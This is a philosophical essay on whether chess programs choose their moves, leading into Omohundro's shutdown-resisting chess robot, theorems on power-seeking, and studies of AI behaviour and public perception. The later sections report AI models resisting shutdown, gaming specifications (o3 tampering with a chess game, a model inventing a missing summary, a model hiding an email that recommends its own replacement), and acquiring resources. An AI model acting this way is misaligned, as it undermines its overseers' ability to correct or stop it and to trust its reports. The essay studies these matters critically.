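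The theorem rules out a shortcut that works for every decider, but a particular decider may still have one. Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe and feel that anything was possible, while his wife knew that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos. Likewise, somebody might write a faster program that plays exactly the same moves as the chess program. The chess program's author can't predict its moves because there are too many lines to check by hand, but Lloyd's proof doesn't rule out overcoming that practical obstacle.

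In Lloyd's test, a decider answers four questions: whether it makes decisions, whether it does so by a process that a computer could simulate, whether it can model itself and other deciders, and whether it can predict its own decisions. If it truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last, it will probably *believe* that it has free will, though the test doesn't show that it does. A thermostat is too simple to model itself. A phone's operating system allots memory to itself as well as to the apps, and Lloyd thinks it seems to meet the criteria, though it need not be conscious. The chess program falls in between, because it works out its own later moves and its opponent's replies but can't represent anything else about either player.

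Randomness would make the program less predictable without bringing it any closer to choosing its moves. If a random-number generator replaced the scoring and picked among the legal moves, nobody could guess the next move, but the position would have no bearing on which legal move the program played. Lloyd says much the same about people who toss a coin because they can't make up their minds, since they don't make the decision themselves. He cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who noted that a decision made by free will is precisely *not* random.

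A choice can also be easy to predict. When the original program can give checkmate in one move, a beginner can see what it will play, but the program still finds the move by the same comparison it uses in a difficult position. Whether the program chooses depends on that comparison, not on how hard the move is to predict.

### "I can, but I won't"

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the comparison counted as a small amount of free will. In "Free Will – Even for Robots", McCarthy (2000) wrote that a car has none, a chess program has a minimal kind and a human has a lot. He was a compatibilist, meaning he thought free will could exist even if earlier causes fully determine what an agent does. He wanted to know which kinds of free will would make robots more useful, and he set aside questions of praise and blame.

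McCarthy explains in what sense a program that is bound to play one particular move could have played another. He imagines cutting the wires that carry a machine's output and feeding in signals by hand. The machine *can* bring something about if some sequence of signals on those wires would do it. He gives an example with three machines, all starting at zero. At the first tick, machine 1 sends a 2 to machine 2, which adds it to a total that never goes down, so the total will never be 1. Machine 1 can make the total 1, because sending a 1 would do it, but it won't. Machine 3 can't, because whatever it sends, the 2 from machine 1 takes the total past 1.

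McCarthy also wrote "can but won't" as a rule of logic:

Can(Result(a, s), s) ∧ Result(a′, s) <good Result(a, s) → ¬WillDo(a′, s)

Here s is the present situation, a and a′ are two actions, and "<good" means "is not as good as". If the agent can reach the result of a, and a′ would lead to something worse, it will not do a′. Suppose the chess program has one move whose worst case scores 0 and another whose worst case scores −6. Both are legal, so it can play either, but it won't play the second. McCarthy credits the phrase "I can, but I won't" to Sarah McCarthy, aged four.

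The wire-cutting test counts too many things as possible to establish choice by itself. Some sequence of outputs would make Johnson and Verdicchio's prime-number program print a sonnet, so by this test the program can write poetry. McCarthy accepted that what a thing can do, in this sense, depends on its place in the world and not on what is inside it. He admitted that by this test a man could jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would get him there. He dealt with such cases by cutting the connection further in, for example at the nerves.

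He has a better reason for favouring the chess program over the car, which is that the program considers alternatives. The prime-number program never compares producing primes with doing anything else, and the random player has every legal move available but compares none of them. The chess program works out what could follow from each move and uses the results to select one. A programmer could point to the lines of code that do this. If choosing means selecting among options by comparing what they lead to, the chess program chooses its moves.

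McCarthy also noted that the chess program goes through its moves one at a time and compares only their scores, whereas a human player compares their consequences in detail. A person can also think about the whole set of options. Players call a position cramped when it offers few moves that aren't disastrous, and they try to cramp their opponents. Shannon's formula gives a tenth of a point for each extra legal move, so a cramped position appears only as a small number in the program's total score. McCarthy wanted robots that could notice they had too few options and arrange to have more next time.

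None of this depends on physics leaving the future open. McCarthy remarked that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

### Goals that help an opponent predict

A chess program needs a scoring rule to compare moves, and people naturally describe that rule as the program's wish to win. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging such descriptions by whether they help predict what a thing will do. Taking the "intentional stance" towards something means treating it as having beliefs and goals and predicting that it will act sensibly on them. List (2024) reports in *Can AI systems have free will?* that Dennett held anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way to be an intentional system by definition.

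The chess program qualifies easily. Its opponent could try to predict its moves by following the electric currents in the machine, which is hopeless, or by working through the code by hand, which would take decades for one move. Or he could assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and so expect it to recapture his queen. Only the last method works during a game. McCarthy imagined superhuman Martians who could use the first method and would not need to mention goals.

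The Martians are a problem for Dennett because the program's goals seem to depend on how clever the observer is. Christian List, a philosopher who builds on Dennett's work, offers a way round this. Successful prediction can be *evidence* that a system really has goals without being the same thing as having them, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

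List says that a being has free will if it meets three conditions, and a judge deciding whether to hold someone responsible looks for roughly the same things. A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets them, but a sleepwalker doesn't. At first sight the chess program does as well:

| Condition | What List requires | What the program has |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional agency | It acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires | A record of the board, and a rule that scores positions |
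| Alternative possibilities | It sometimes has several courses of action to choose from | A list of legal moves |
| Causal control | Its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does | A scoring rule that determines which move it plays |

To check causal control, List asks whether the action would fail to happen without the mental state, and whether it would still happen with that state in other, similar circumstances. If an engineer lowers the queen's value from nine points to one, the program will start giving up its queen for a knight. If the engineer restores the old value and runs the program on a different computer, it will guard its queen again. So the scoring rule controls the play, and the details of the circuits matter much less.

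The second condition seems to conflict with the program's determinism. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Someone who knows only that a strong player wants to win from a given position may find two or three possible moves, while someone who also knows the exact code will find only one. List thinks the broader description is the relevant one for free will, as long as it best explains what the system does.

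Yet List denies that a chess computer has free will. One can describe the computer as a system that moves from one board position to the next by a fixed rule. This description mentions no goals or choices, but he thinks it explains the play as well as one that does. The same goes for a thermostat, so he considers it an over-interpretation to credit either with free will. In a draft from the end of 2024, List attributed free will to a system only if explaining it required viewing it as a choosing agent. In the March 2025 version, that view need only be better than the alternatives, but he reaches the same conclusion about the chess computer.

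List's argument is weaker than it looks, because nobody could write out the rule position by position. Any usable version has to refer to the program's objective, as in "play the move with the highest worst-case score", and List concedes in a footnote that such a rule may not eliminate choice. He also allows that an AI system could qualify if it is so complex that explaining it without goals is practically infeasible. The chess program is already that complex for an opponent, but an engineer looking for a bug can read the code without supposing that the program wants anything.

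McCarthy and List agree that the program goes through its possible moves, scores them and plays the best. McCarthy calls that a little free will, but List thinks free will requires a system that people can't explain as well in other terms.

### From the chess program to recent AI

Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, thinks that some recent AI systems pass. His *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) considers agents that combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with components for memory, planning and carrying out plans. He writes that such an agent creates goals for itself, breaks them into concrete plans and adjusts its tactics in response to feedback. The chess program doesn't create goals for itself. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela found that generative AI meets all three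 conditions.

Martela's evidence is thin. The university's press release, which Neuroscience News carried, names only two cases, an agent called Voyager that plays the video game Minecraft and a fictional killer drone called Spitenik. An observer is supposed to establish "functional" free will by watching a system, which is impossible with a fictional drone. The Debrief quotes Martela as saying that people need to assume such agents have free will if they want to understand and predict them. This is Dennett's argument with "free will" in place of "goals", and the replacement needs further support, because a chess player who expects his queen to be recaptured needs to assume only that the program plays to win.

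The term also suggests blame. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that List conflates "functional autonomy" with the kind of free will that makes someone responsible. This is not entirely fair, since List says outright that responsibility requires more than free will, including a capacity for moral thought. But he introduces his conditions with courtroom examples, so a reader could easily conclude that a machine that meets them should be held responsible for its actions.

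### What the program lacks

Even if the program chooses its moves, it can't choose whether to try to win. A grandfather playing chess with a child may let her win because he would rather see her pleased. The program can't weigh winning against her pleasure, or against anything else its score leaves out. It resembles Frankfurt's wanton in this respect.

People may not be able to abandon their deepest aims at will either. Martin Luther supposedly said, when told to renounce his criticism of the Church, that he could do no other. Dennett thought Luther acted freely even if this was literally true. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by giving up values he wasn't prepared to abandon. On both readings, Luther knew what the alternative was and stood by his position. The chess program has never compared playing to win with any other aim, so it can't stand by its aim in the same way.

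The program also follows the rules of chess without conceiving of them as rules. It never makes an illegal move because illegal moves never appear on its list. A human player could slip a captured rook back onto the board while his opponent is looking away, but he knows he mustn't and usually doesn't. This is Kant's distinction between behaving according to a law and acting on one's idea of it. McCarthy thought the second ability could be useful in robots. He noted that the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories treat the law against harming people as a text they must interpret, because they have to imagine their choices and what would follow from them. A chess program would be closer to the human player if it stored its rules as statements and could work out what would happen if it broke one.

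A third difference is that the program has nothing at stake, since losing doesn't hurt it. Delacroix makes a similar point about habits. A program may store and reuse the results of earlier calculations, but a person's habits are bound up with bodily feeling, and breaking one, such as smoking, can be painful. But people often make choices in which they have nothing to gain or lose. For example, a stranger who judges a village cake competition still chooses a winner. The lack of a stake shows only that the program doesn't care about its moves, not that it doesn't select them.

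No one can hold the program to account, either. If it loses a game that it should have won, the programmer has to explain why. The program may still choose its moves, since a small child chooses between two toys long before anyone holds her fully responsible for what she does. On Spiegel's reading of Dennett, a computer, like an infant or a complex animal, can be an intentional agent without being a moral one. But the chess program doesn't answer for its actions and can't question its aims, and human autonomy, as philosophers use the term, includes both.

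### Whether treating it as autonomous is up to us

Computationalists, who hold that human thinking is itself computation, will say that a better program could supply what is missing, including the ability to question an aim. List quotes Dennett as saying that a person is an assemblage of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them a mindless mechanism, with no extra ingredient. If mindless parts can make up a being that governs itself, then having mindless parts doesn't rule out a machine governing itself.

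Johnson and Verdicchio reply that, whether or not computationalism is true, treating what goes on in a computer as the equivalent of human autonomy requires "a human decision".

This fails as an answer to computationalism. Treating something as autonomous does take a human decision, but computationalism is about what the thing can do. For centuries, English law treated a married woman as unable to make most contracts of her own. That decision had no effect on whether she could understand a contract and decide to sign it. Similarly, if a machine could examine its aims and revise them for reasons, refusing to call it autonomous would not take that ability away.

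The reply is much more convincing about answerability, which depends partly on arrangements between people. Courts can hold companies liable because legislators and judges have made rules that allow it. Learning how a chess program works inside would not by itself make the program liable for anything. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that people would have to decide to make it liable, and people could decide not to even if the program met all of List's conditions.

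### How far the difference is one of degree

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in "Autonomy and Artificiality", treated autonomy as having several dimensions. She is one of several writers who reject a single dividing line between people and machines. A chess program rates very differently on different dimensions. It needs no human help during a game and compares far more lines of play than a grandmaster could, but it cannot reconsider its purpose. A single overall score for autonomy would hide that inability, which matters most here.

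Delacroix argues that people develop their norms out of norms and expectations they have already received, and she sees a parallel in programs that learn from their surroundings. She rejects the popular distinction that people originate their own norms while machines get theirs from somebody else. She calls it a mistake to think that true autonomy requires starting something with no basis in earlier norms, and suggests that this mistake influenced the French revolutionaries when they felt the need for a new calendar. A girl who learns chess gets the rules from her parents and her openings from books. Samuel's draughts program similarly started with a list of features from Samuel and worked out most of the weights by playing.

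The girl and Samuel's program differ in how much of what they were given they can revise. The girl may decide at fifteen that she plays too cautiously, or that chess has taken up enough of her life. Samuel's program could change how much weight it gave to mobility, but not the standard it used to make that change. One can imagine a long series of programs between the two, each able to revise a little more of what its makers gave it. It is hard to say where in the series a new kind of thing would appear, which is a good reason to think the difference is one of degree. But a difference of degree can still be enormous, and someone who believes that today's chess program has interests of its own, and might act on them against its owner, is badly wrong about where it falls in the series.

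How far the series could go is disputed. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig has argued that an AI could come to revise its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. It is puzzling how it could do so. If the chess program had to score the option of no longer trying to win, it would use the expected effect on its games, and the option would get a low score. A program that revised its final goal for a reason would need some other standard to judge it by, and one can then ask where that standard came from. People face the same regress when they question their own values, and they do sometimes change them, so the puzzle doesn't rule out a machine that could. If Totschnig is right, such a machine would be much closer to governing itself than the chess program is, and its makers would have less reason to be sure what it would later pursue.

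## Omohundro's chess robot that resists being switched off

Totschnig thinks an AI could come to revise its final goals. Omohundro (2007) argued instead, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that an advanced machine would usually defend its original goal and the power supply it needs to pursue that goal. He wanted to show that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. The published version (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro claimed that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for people's safety.

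Johnson and Verdicchio cite this robot to show that experts also confuse the two kinds of autonomy. Their criticism fails if we can derive the robot's resistance without assuming that it has a will.

### Ninety wins against none

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the robot a single aim, to win as many games as possible against good players. Suppose it expects to win 90 more games if people leave it on and none if they switch it off for good. It can prevent the shutdown, but doing so would take time away from chess and mean one fewer win. Resisting still leaves 89 expected wins, so a robot that always takes the action with the most expected wins will resist.

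The calculation needs four premises:

1. The robot picks the action with the highest expected number of wins, and it counts games that it has not yet started.
2. It can represent the switch, and can work out that no wins follow once someone has used it.
3. It has some means of affecting the switch or the person reaching for it.
4. Nothing in its goal counts against using those means.

A fear of death is not on the list, and neither is a will. The exact numbers matter little, but some changes to the situation reverse the result:

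| Situation | Expected wins if it complies | Expected wins if it resists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will certainly switch it off for good | 0 | 89 | Resists |
| The same, but resistance works only one time in ten | 0 | 8.9 | Resists |
| There is a 1 per cent chance that people will switch it off for good | 89.1 | 89 | Complies |
| People will switch it off overnight, when it has no games | 90 | 89 | Complies |
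| People will certainly switch it off for good, and its goal subtracts 100 wins for resisting | 0 | −11 | Complies |

In the second row, the robot has nothing to lose, so it tries something that will probably fail. In the third and fourth, it meets all four premises and still leaves the switch alone, because interfering isn't worth a win. The last row removes the fourth premise, but the penalty has to be big enough. If the designers had subtracted 50 wins instead of 100, resisting would still leave the robot 39 wins ahead, and they might not discover their error until it had a long series of games left to play.

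Omohundro then supposes that the roboticist will come back ten times and that the robot gives up one win each time it fends him off, which leaves it with 80 wins. If it gives up two wins to get rid of him permanently, it has 88. Its goal gives murder no negative weight, so the robot kills him.

Omohundro derives other behaviour in the same way. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it play draughts as well, since it would then play less chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate aims help with many final goals in many situations, so many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Omohundro (2016) explained in *The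 Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that he had picked chess because it is simple to understand and seems harmless.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) used economics to argue that we should expect a machine to maximise something. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel without ever becoming better off. Omohundro expected a machine that can rewrite its own software to remove faults like this. According to a theorem in economics, an agent without such faults behaves as if it maximised the expected value of *some* utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

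But the theorem does not determine which function a machine maximises. A robot that always lets people switch it off may also be maximising a function, one that gives a very high value to letting them do so. A machine can avoid circular preferences without valuing only future chess wins. The first premise therefore needs support from how engineers have built or trained a particular machine.

### Who put the knife in its hand

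Johnson and Verdicchio accuse Omohundro of taking the metaphors "self-protection", "drive" and even "goal" literally. But Omohundro had already defined drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He later pointed out that his argument covers anything trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. A company may lobby against a law that would close it down, and nobody explains this by saying the company is afraid to die.

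One can also restate the argument without the disputed words. A program estimates how many games it will win after each available action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its estimate is zero for every action that leads to someone cutting the power. The conclusion that the robot will resist being switched off still follows, so it does not depend on the metaphor.

Omohundro's own language encouraged the misreading that the machine would be malevolent. In the Memphis lecture he imagined designers making a system feel "nauseous" at the thought of changing its own code, and he has compared the chess robot to a paranoid sociopath. The complaint about his language is justified, but it does not refute any of the four premises.

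Johnson and Verdicchio's objection about hardware is stronger. They say that a chess-playing robot would be directed at playing chess. To stab someone, it would need an arm that could handle a knife, sensors to locate the victim and its own moving parts, and software to connect them. Chess requires none of this, so someone would have had to add it. Johnson and Verdicchio doubt that the robot can represent the switch in its calculation or do anything about it.

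The objection is decisive for an ordinary chess program, which only compares the legal moves in a position. None of those moves affects its power supply. A faster computer would let the program search further ahead, but still only through chess positions, so getting better at chess would not make it start defending its power supply.

The blog post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, takes Omohundro to be describing the kind of AI that already exists. This is only partly fair, because he was talking about "sufficiently powerful" systems, though he added that every system discussed at the conference would end up behaving this way through learning and self-improvement. He assumed that a machine improving itself would also come to understand and affect more of the world. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that his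 robot would require a radically different kind of computing, and that nobody knows whether this is possible. Elsewhere in their paper, they say more confidently that the machines in such scenarios are impossible with any computing available in 2017 or in the foreseeable future.

They are right that a machine can make each movement only on an instruction in its memory, but a plan is a combination of movements. A robot arm that can pick up a bishop and put it down on any square can also push a hand away from a switch, if the program controlling it can compare the results of different movements. The programmer only has to supply the movements and the comparison.

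Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether a machine could reach a goal people have set for it in ways those people did not foresee. Deep Blue and AlphaGo had already done so, though they could make only legal moves.

A machine may not need an arm to resist being switched off. *The shutdown problem*, a paper on the decision theory of off switches, lists things that a digital agent might do, such as making promises or threats, copying itself to new servers, and blocking people's access to its power source. A program can do most of these with an internet connection, which people readily give to software.

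Johnson and Verdicchio finally trace the robot's goal back to a person. They say that if its designer knows it will keep playing chess at the cost of a human life, it is irresponsible to give it the means to kill and let it loose. Few people would disagree, but Omohundro was warning designers who think a chess goal is harmless and have never worked out what else the robot might do to achieve it. Such designers may well be negligent, but blaming them does not make the robot any safer.

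The two sides therefore agree that people must design these machines carefully. Omohundro recommended giving them cooperative goals and creating laws to restrain them. They disagree about what a robot would do if nobody thought about the off switch and so gave it no instructions about it. Johnson and Verdicchio expect the robot to ignore the switch, while Omohundro expects it to resist being switched off.

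### Fetching coffee, and most other goals

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made Omohundro's argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) using a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee while switched off. That reason depends on its goal and disappears once the coffee has arrived.

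Russell's remedy is to make the robot unsure of what people want. Suppose it thinks that its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to its owner, and that the owner knows which. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the average result is −5. If it leaves the switch alone, the owner will let a good plan continue and stop a bad one, which is then worth 0. The average is now +5, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch working. This depends on the robot remaining unsure and on the owner being a good judge. If the robot became certain that its plan was worth +10, it would gain nothing by letting the owner stop it.

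Two examples can't show how many goals give a machine a reason to stay on. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found Omohundro's argument intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, so they built a mathematical model of it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems about a broad class of situations. They were responding partly to sceptics, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thought the whole worry might come from treating AI systems as if they were human.

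Their theorems concern Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, the actions an agent can take in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward over time.

A small example shows how the proof works. A robot stands at a fork. One path leads to "off", where it stays for ever. The other leads to a junction from which it can go to the chess room, the library or the garden, and stay there. Only its final location affects its reward. If a reward function makes "off" the best of the four, swapping the rewards for "off" and the chess room gives a reward function that makes the chess room best. The same swap works for the library and the garden. So for every reward function that makes "off" best, there are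 three that make staying on best. If the robot had a thousand places to go instead of three, there would be a thousand.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's state and R(s) is the reward for being there. V* is the most reward the agent can collect from that state onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of "off" is ½, because the agent can collect only that state's reward. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of ⅔,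 which is the average of the higher of two such numbers.

"Seeking power" in the title therefore just means moving to a state that keeps more options open. A robot that heads for the junction is seeking power, even if it then stays in the garden forever. The word "power" is as likely to mislead a casual reader as "drive" is.

The theorems treat all conceivable reward functions alike, but a designer picks one on purpose and may include a penalty for tampering with the switch. The theorems also describe agents that behave optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli acknowledged that trained agents need not be close to optimal and that real agents cannot observe everything around them. They extended the analysis to other ways of making decisions, including random ones and ones learned from experience. Turner has since come to think that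 optimal policies are a misleading way to approach the problem.

It also isn't obvious that the reward people use in training describes what the trained system will pursue. According to a footnote in the original paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, it roughly does in chess with a reward for winning, but sometimes doesn't elsewhere. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how far such theorems bear on the likelihood that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale.

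The theorems answer the charge of anthropomorphism, because the three-to-one count at the fork comes from the layout of the paths and would be the same for anything that followed an optimal policy. The theorems also make the fourth premise look easy to satisfy by accident, since most goals include nothing about off switches. They do not show that any real machine meets the first premise.

### Language models told to win at chess

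When Johnson and Verdicchio wrote, a machine that played chess could do little except play chess. A language model working as an agent can be told to win a game and can also use the computer the game runs on. In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, used such agents in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. Specification gaming means scoring well on a task in a way the people who set it did not intend.

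The researchers told the models to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Some models interfered with the game instead of trying to outplay Stockfish, especially when the researchers told them that they could not win by normal play. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, report that OpenAI's model o3 attempted to interfere in 74 per cent of its games and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 8 per cent.

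Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, accept the finding for o3 but criticise the researchers for counting unexpected moves as hacks. The researchers reasoned that an agent might play such moves to confuse its opponent, but language models often play bad moves, so an unexpected move may simply be a mistake.

The o3 result is still a problem for the view that a chess-playing machine will be directed at playing chess. The model's task was to win at chess, and in most games it attempted something other than a chess move. Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that the researchers made this possible by giving it access to more than the board. They would be right, but people give agents this kind of access every day because the agents are of little use without it.

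The study gives less support to Omohundro's wider claim. The models faced no threat of being switched off, so the study tested whether they would use unintended means to reach a goal, not whether they would protect themselves. The gap between 74 and 8 per cent is also hard to reconcile with a universal drive. The DeepSeek model may not have noticed what it could do, or its training may have discouraged it from doing it, and the rates alone don't show which.

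Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, considered the chess test a single toy setting. They looked for the same sort of behaviour in eight other settings instead, five of which involved no coding. In one, a model had a sales quota that it could meet only by recording an invalid sale. In another, it had to summarise several articles, but one article's file was empty. A version of Anthropic's Claude read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of the missing article.

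Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent. These are relative increases, so a rise of 170 per cent would take a model from gaming 10 per cent of tasks to 27 per cent.

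Part of the rise may reflect ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to game them. But training may also have contributed, since much of it consisted of coding and mathematics, and the average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. If training is responsible, then people put the behaviour there, as Johnson and Verdicchio argue, but they did not have to intend it, as Omohundro argues.

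### A drive or an unclear instruction

Researchers have also tested whether language models will let people shut them down mid-task, and some models have sometimes prevented it. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, describes resistance to shutdown as one of several "basic drives" that AI systems are beginning to show.

Summerfield and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support language of this kind. Their title refers to research in the 1960s and 1970s that tried to teach human language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which her trainers took as evidence that she could combine words. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim, until he recorded and counted all of Nim's signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.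 Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange. Nim may have learned only that if he kept signing, someone would eventually give him one.

They suspect that some AI researchers are making the same mistake by collecting striking episodes and attributing them to motives without ruling out a more ordinary explanation. In a typical shutdown test, a model receives one instruction to complete as many tasks as possible and another to shut itself down. If it sometimes follows the first, it may only be responding inconsistently to conflicting instructions. They compare this to telling a model to recommend dessert A and also telling it that dessert B is better. The model would probably recommend A sometimes and B at other times, and nobody would consider that inconsistency a threat to humanity.

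The comparison with a model that wavers between two desserts is a good reason not to infer a survival instinct from a shutdown test, but it does not show that the behaviour is harmless. If a model that controls a power station wavers between finishing its work and stopping when the operator tells it to, people may die, whatever the cause of the wavering.

Summerfield and colleagues also say that a model that causes harm by following instructions is considerably less worrying than one that forms malign goals of its own, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. But Omohundro's robot forms no malign goal. It pursues exactly the aim its makers gave it, and it resists being switched off because they forgot to mention the switch. Its resistance can be explained both as following an instruction and as having a drive, in Omohundro's sense of the word.

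Experiments can test how far people can tell models what to do. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried telling models explicitly not to exploit particular features of a task, and also tried offering them a way to give up. Both measures reduced gaming substantially, which suggests that unclear instructions had caused much of it. Some gaming remained with either measure, so unclear instructions had not caused all of it.

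They also varied how much reasoning a model did before it acted. If gaming were like a reflex, more reasoning should give a model a chance to correct itself. All the models tested this way gamed more often at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but the difference was small and the margins of error overlapped in half the cases. This is weak evidence that the models work out that gaming will raise their scores, and it doesn't show whether they would resist being switched off.

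One of their eight settings comes closer to self-protection. A model sorts a user's emails into those to read and those to ignore. In one version, a colleague's email recommends replacing the user's email assistant, the model itself. In the other, the colleague recommends replacing the assistant for Slack, a messaging service. The researchers count only how much more often the model hides the first email than the second. Summerfield and colleagues ask for this sort of control condition, since a model that is merely bad at sorting email should treat both alike. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues would attribute a difference to pursuit of a high rating, while someone else could call it self-preservation.

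Omohundro's calculation suggests a better test, because it predicts when a machine will resist. Researchers could tell a model that it has 90 games left to play, or one, or none, and in some trials promise to switch it back on before the next game. If the model is protecting its wins, it should resist most with 90 games left and not at all with none. If conflicting orders are the cause, the number of games should make little difference, and clearly stating which order takes priority should end the resistance. A model might also resist because it is imitating the many stories in its training data about machines that resist being switched off, and it might then do so even with no games left.

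## Experiments on what people infer from the word "autonomous"

The confusion claim is that the word "autonomous" makes people see a will in a machine and fear it for that reason. Researchers have to test this on people, unlike the experiments on chess agents and off switches, which measured what machines do. A few robotics researchers had studied related questions before 2017, and psychologists have since run better experiments. The label seems to make people see slightly more of a mind in a machine, but it is much less clear that this frightens them.

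### What the label adds to a machine

The closest test so far is in Dawtry and Callan's *Hazardous machinery* (2023). They wrote 24 short accounts of accidents in which a machine injured someone. In one, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt in a car factory when a metal rod that the machine is moving pierces his shoulder. Some participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others read that "a fabrication machine" was. The rest of the account was the same.

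Each of the 145 participants read eight accounts, four with a robot and four with a machine. They then rated the robot or machine from 1 to 7 on statements about its agency (abilities such as planning and self-control) and whether it was to blame. The robots scored 0.27 points higher than the machines on agency and 0.29 points higher on blame. When Dawtry and Callan repeated the experiment with 143 new people, the differences were 0.30 and 0.35.

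These effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. The label moved the average agency rating by about a twentieth of the length of the 1-to-7 scale. Some of that difference may also come from the word "robot", which brings to mind metal people from films, and these experiments can't show how much came from "autonomous" alone. A third group reading about "an autonomous machine" would have helped separate the two.

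Some of the difference may not be a mistake. One of the agency statements was that the robot or machine "can influence the outcome of situations". Someone who reads that a device is an autonomous robot can reasonably guess that it has sensors and adjusts what it does, and so rate it higher without thinking it has a will.

In a third experiment, Dawtry and Callan kept the label the same and changed the abilities. They described an armed military robot to 282 people. One version had better sensors, recognised and tracked targets better, and needed less human oversight. It scored 4.24 for agency, against 3.15 for the simpler version. That difference is more than three times the one the label produced. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways, but it suggests that people pay more attention to what a machine can do than to what it is called.

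In their second experiment, Dawtry and Callan also asked whether the robot or machine could feel anything. The answers were close to the bottom of the scale for both, and the label made almost no difference (0.01 points). This matters because the philosopher Eddy Nahmias and his colleagues found, in "When Do Robots Have Free Will?" (2020), that the more people thought a robot could feel, and especially that it could have emotions, the more willing they were to say it had free will. They suggested that most people think a being has free will only if things matter to it.

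If that is right, the people who read about the factory accident probably thought the robot could plan and control itself a little better than an ordinary machine, but did not think it had interests of its own or the kind of will Johnson and Verdicchio describe. The confusion claim requires people to attribute interests to the machine, because a machine without interests has no reason to turn on its owners for its own sake.

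People may also mean something different by "autonomous" than engineers do. Yochanan Bigman and his colleagues, whose argument HealthExec summarises, write that scientists call a robot autonomous if it can function alone for long periods in a changing, real-world environment. In Dawtry and Callan's account of the same argument, most people lack the expertise to judge this, so they rely more on how autonomous the robot seems to them. That fits Johnson and Verdicchio's view that laypeople fall back on what they know about humans, but it does not show how far they take the comparison.

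### Whether blaming the robot lets people off

Much of the early research was about blame rather than fear. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. They found that people gave a more autonomous robot more credit and more blame, and gave themselves and the other participants less. Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan later told some participants that a robot was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. According to NC State, these participants usually blamed the robot when an error occurred.

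Both results could occur even if everyone understood the word. "The human was only monitoring it" is information about who did what, and it would be odd to ignore it. Dawtry and Callan avoided this problem by not saying who was in control, but their measure of blame in the accident experiments included the statement that the robot or machine "caused this accident to happen". Someone could agree with that without misunderstanding "autonomous", since even a loose roof tile can cause an accident. Agreement with the other two statements, that it was morally responsible and that it was blameworthy, is better evidence of confusion.

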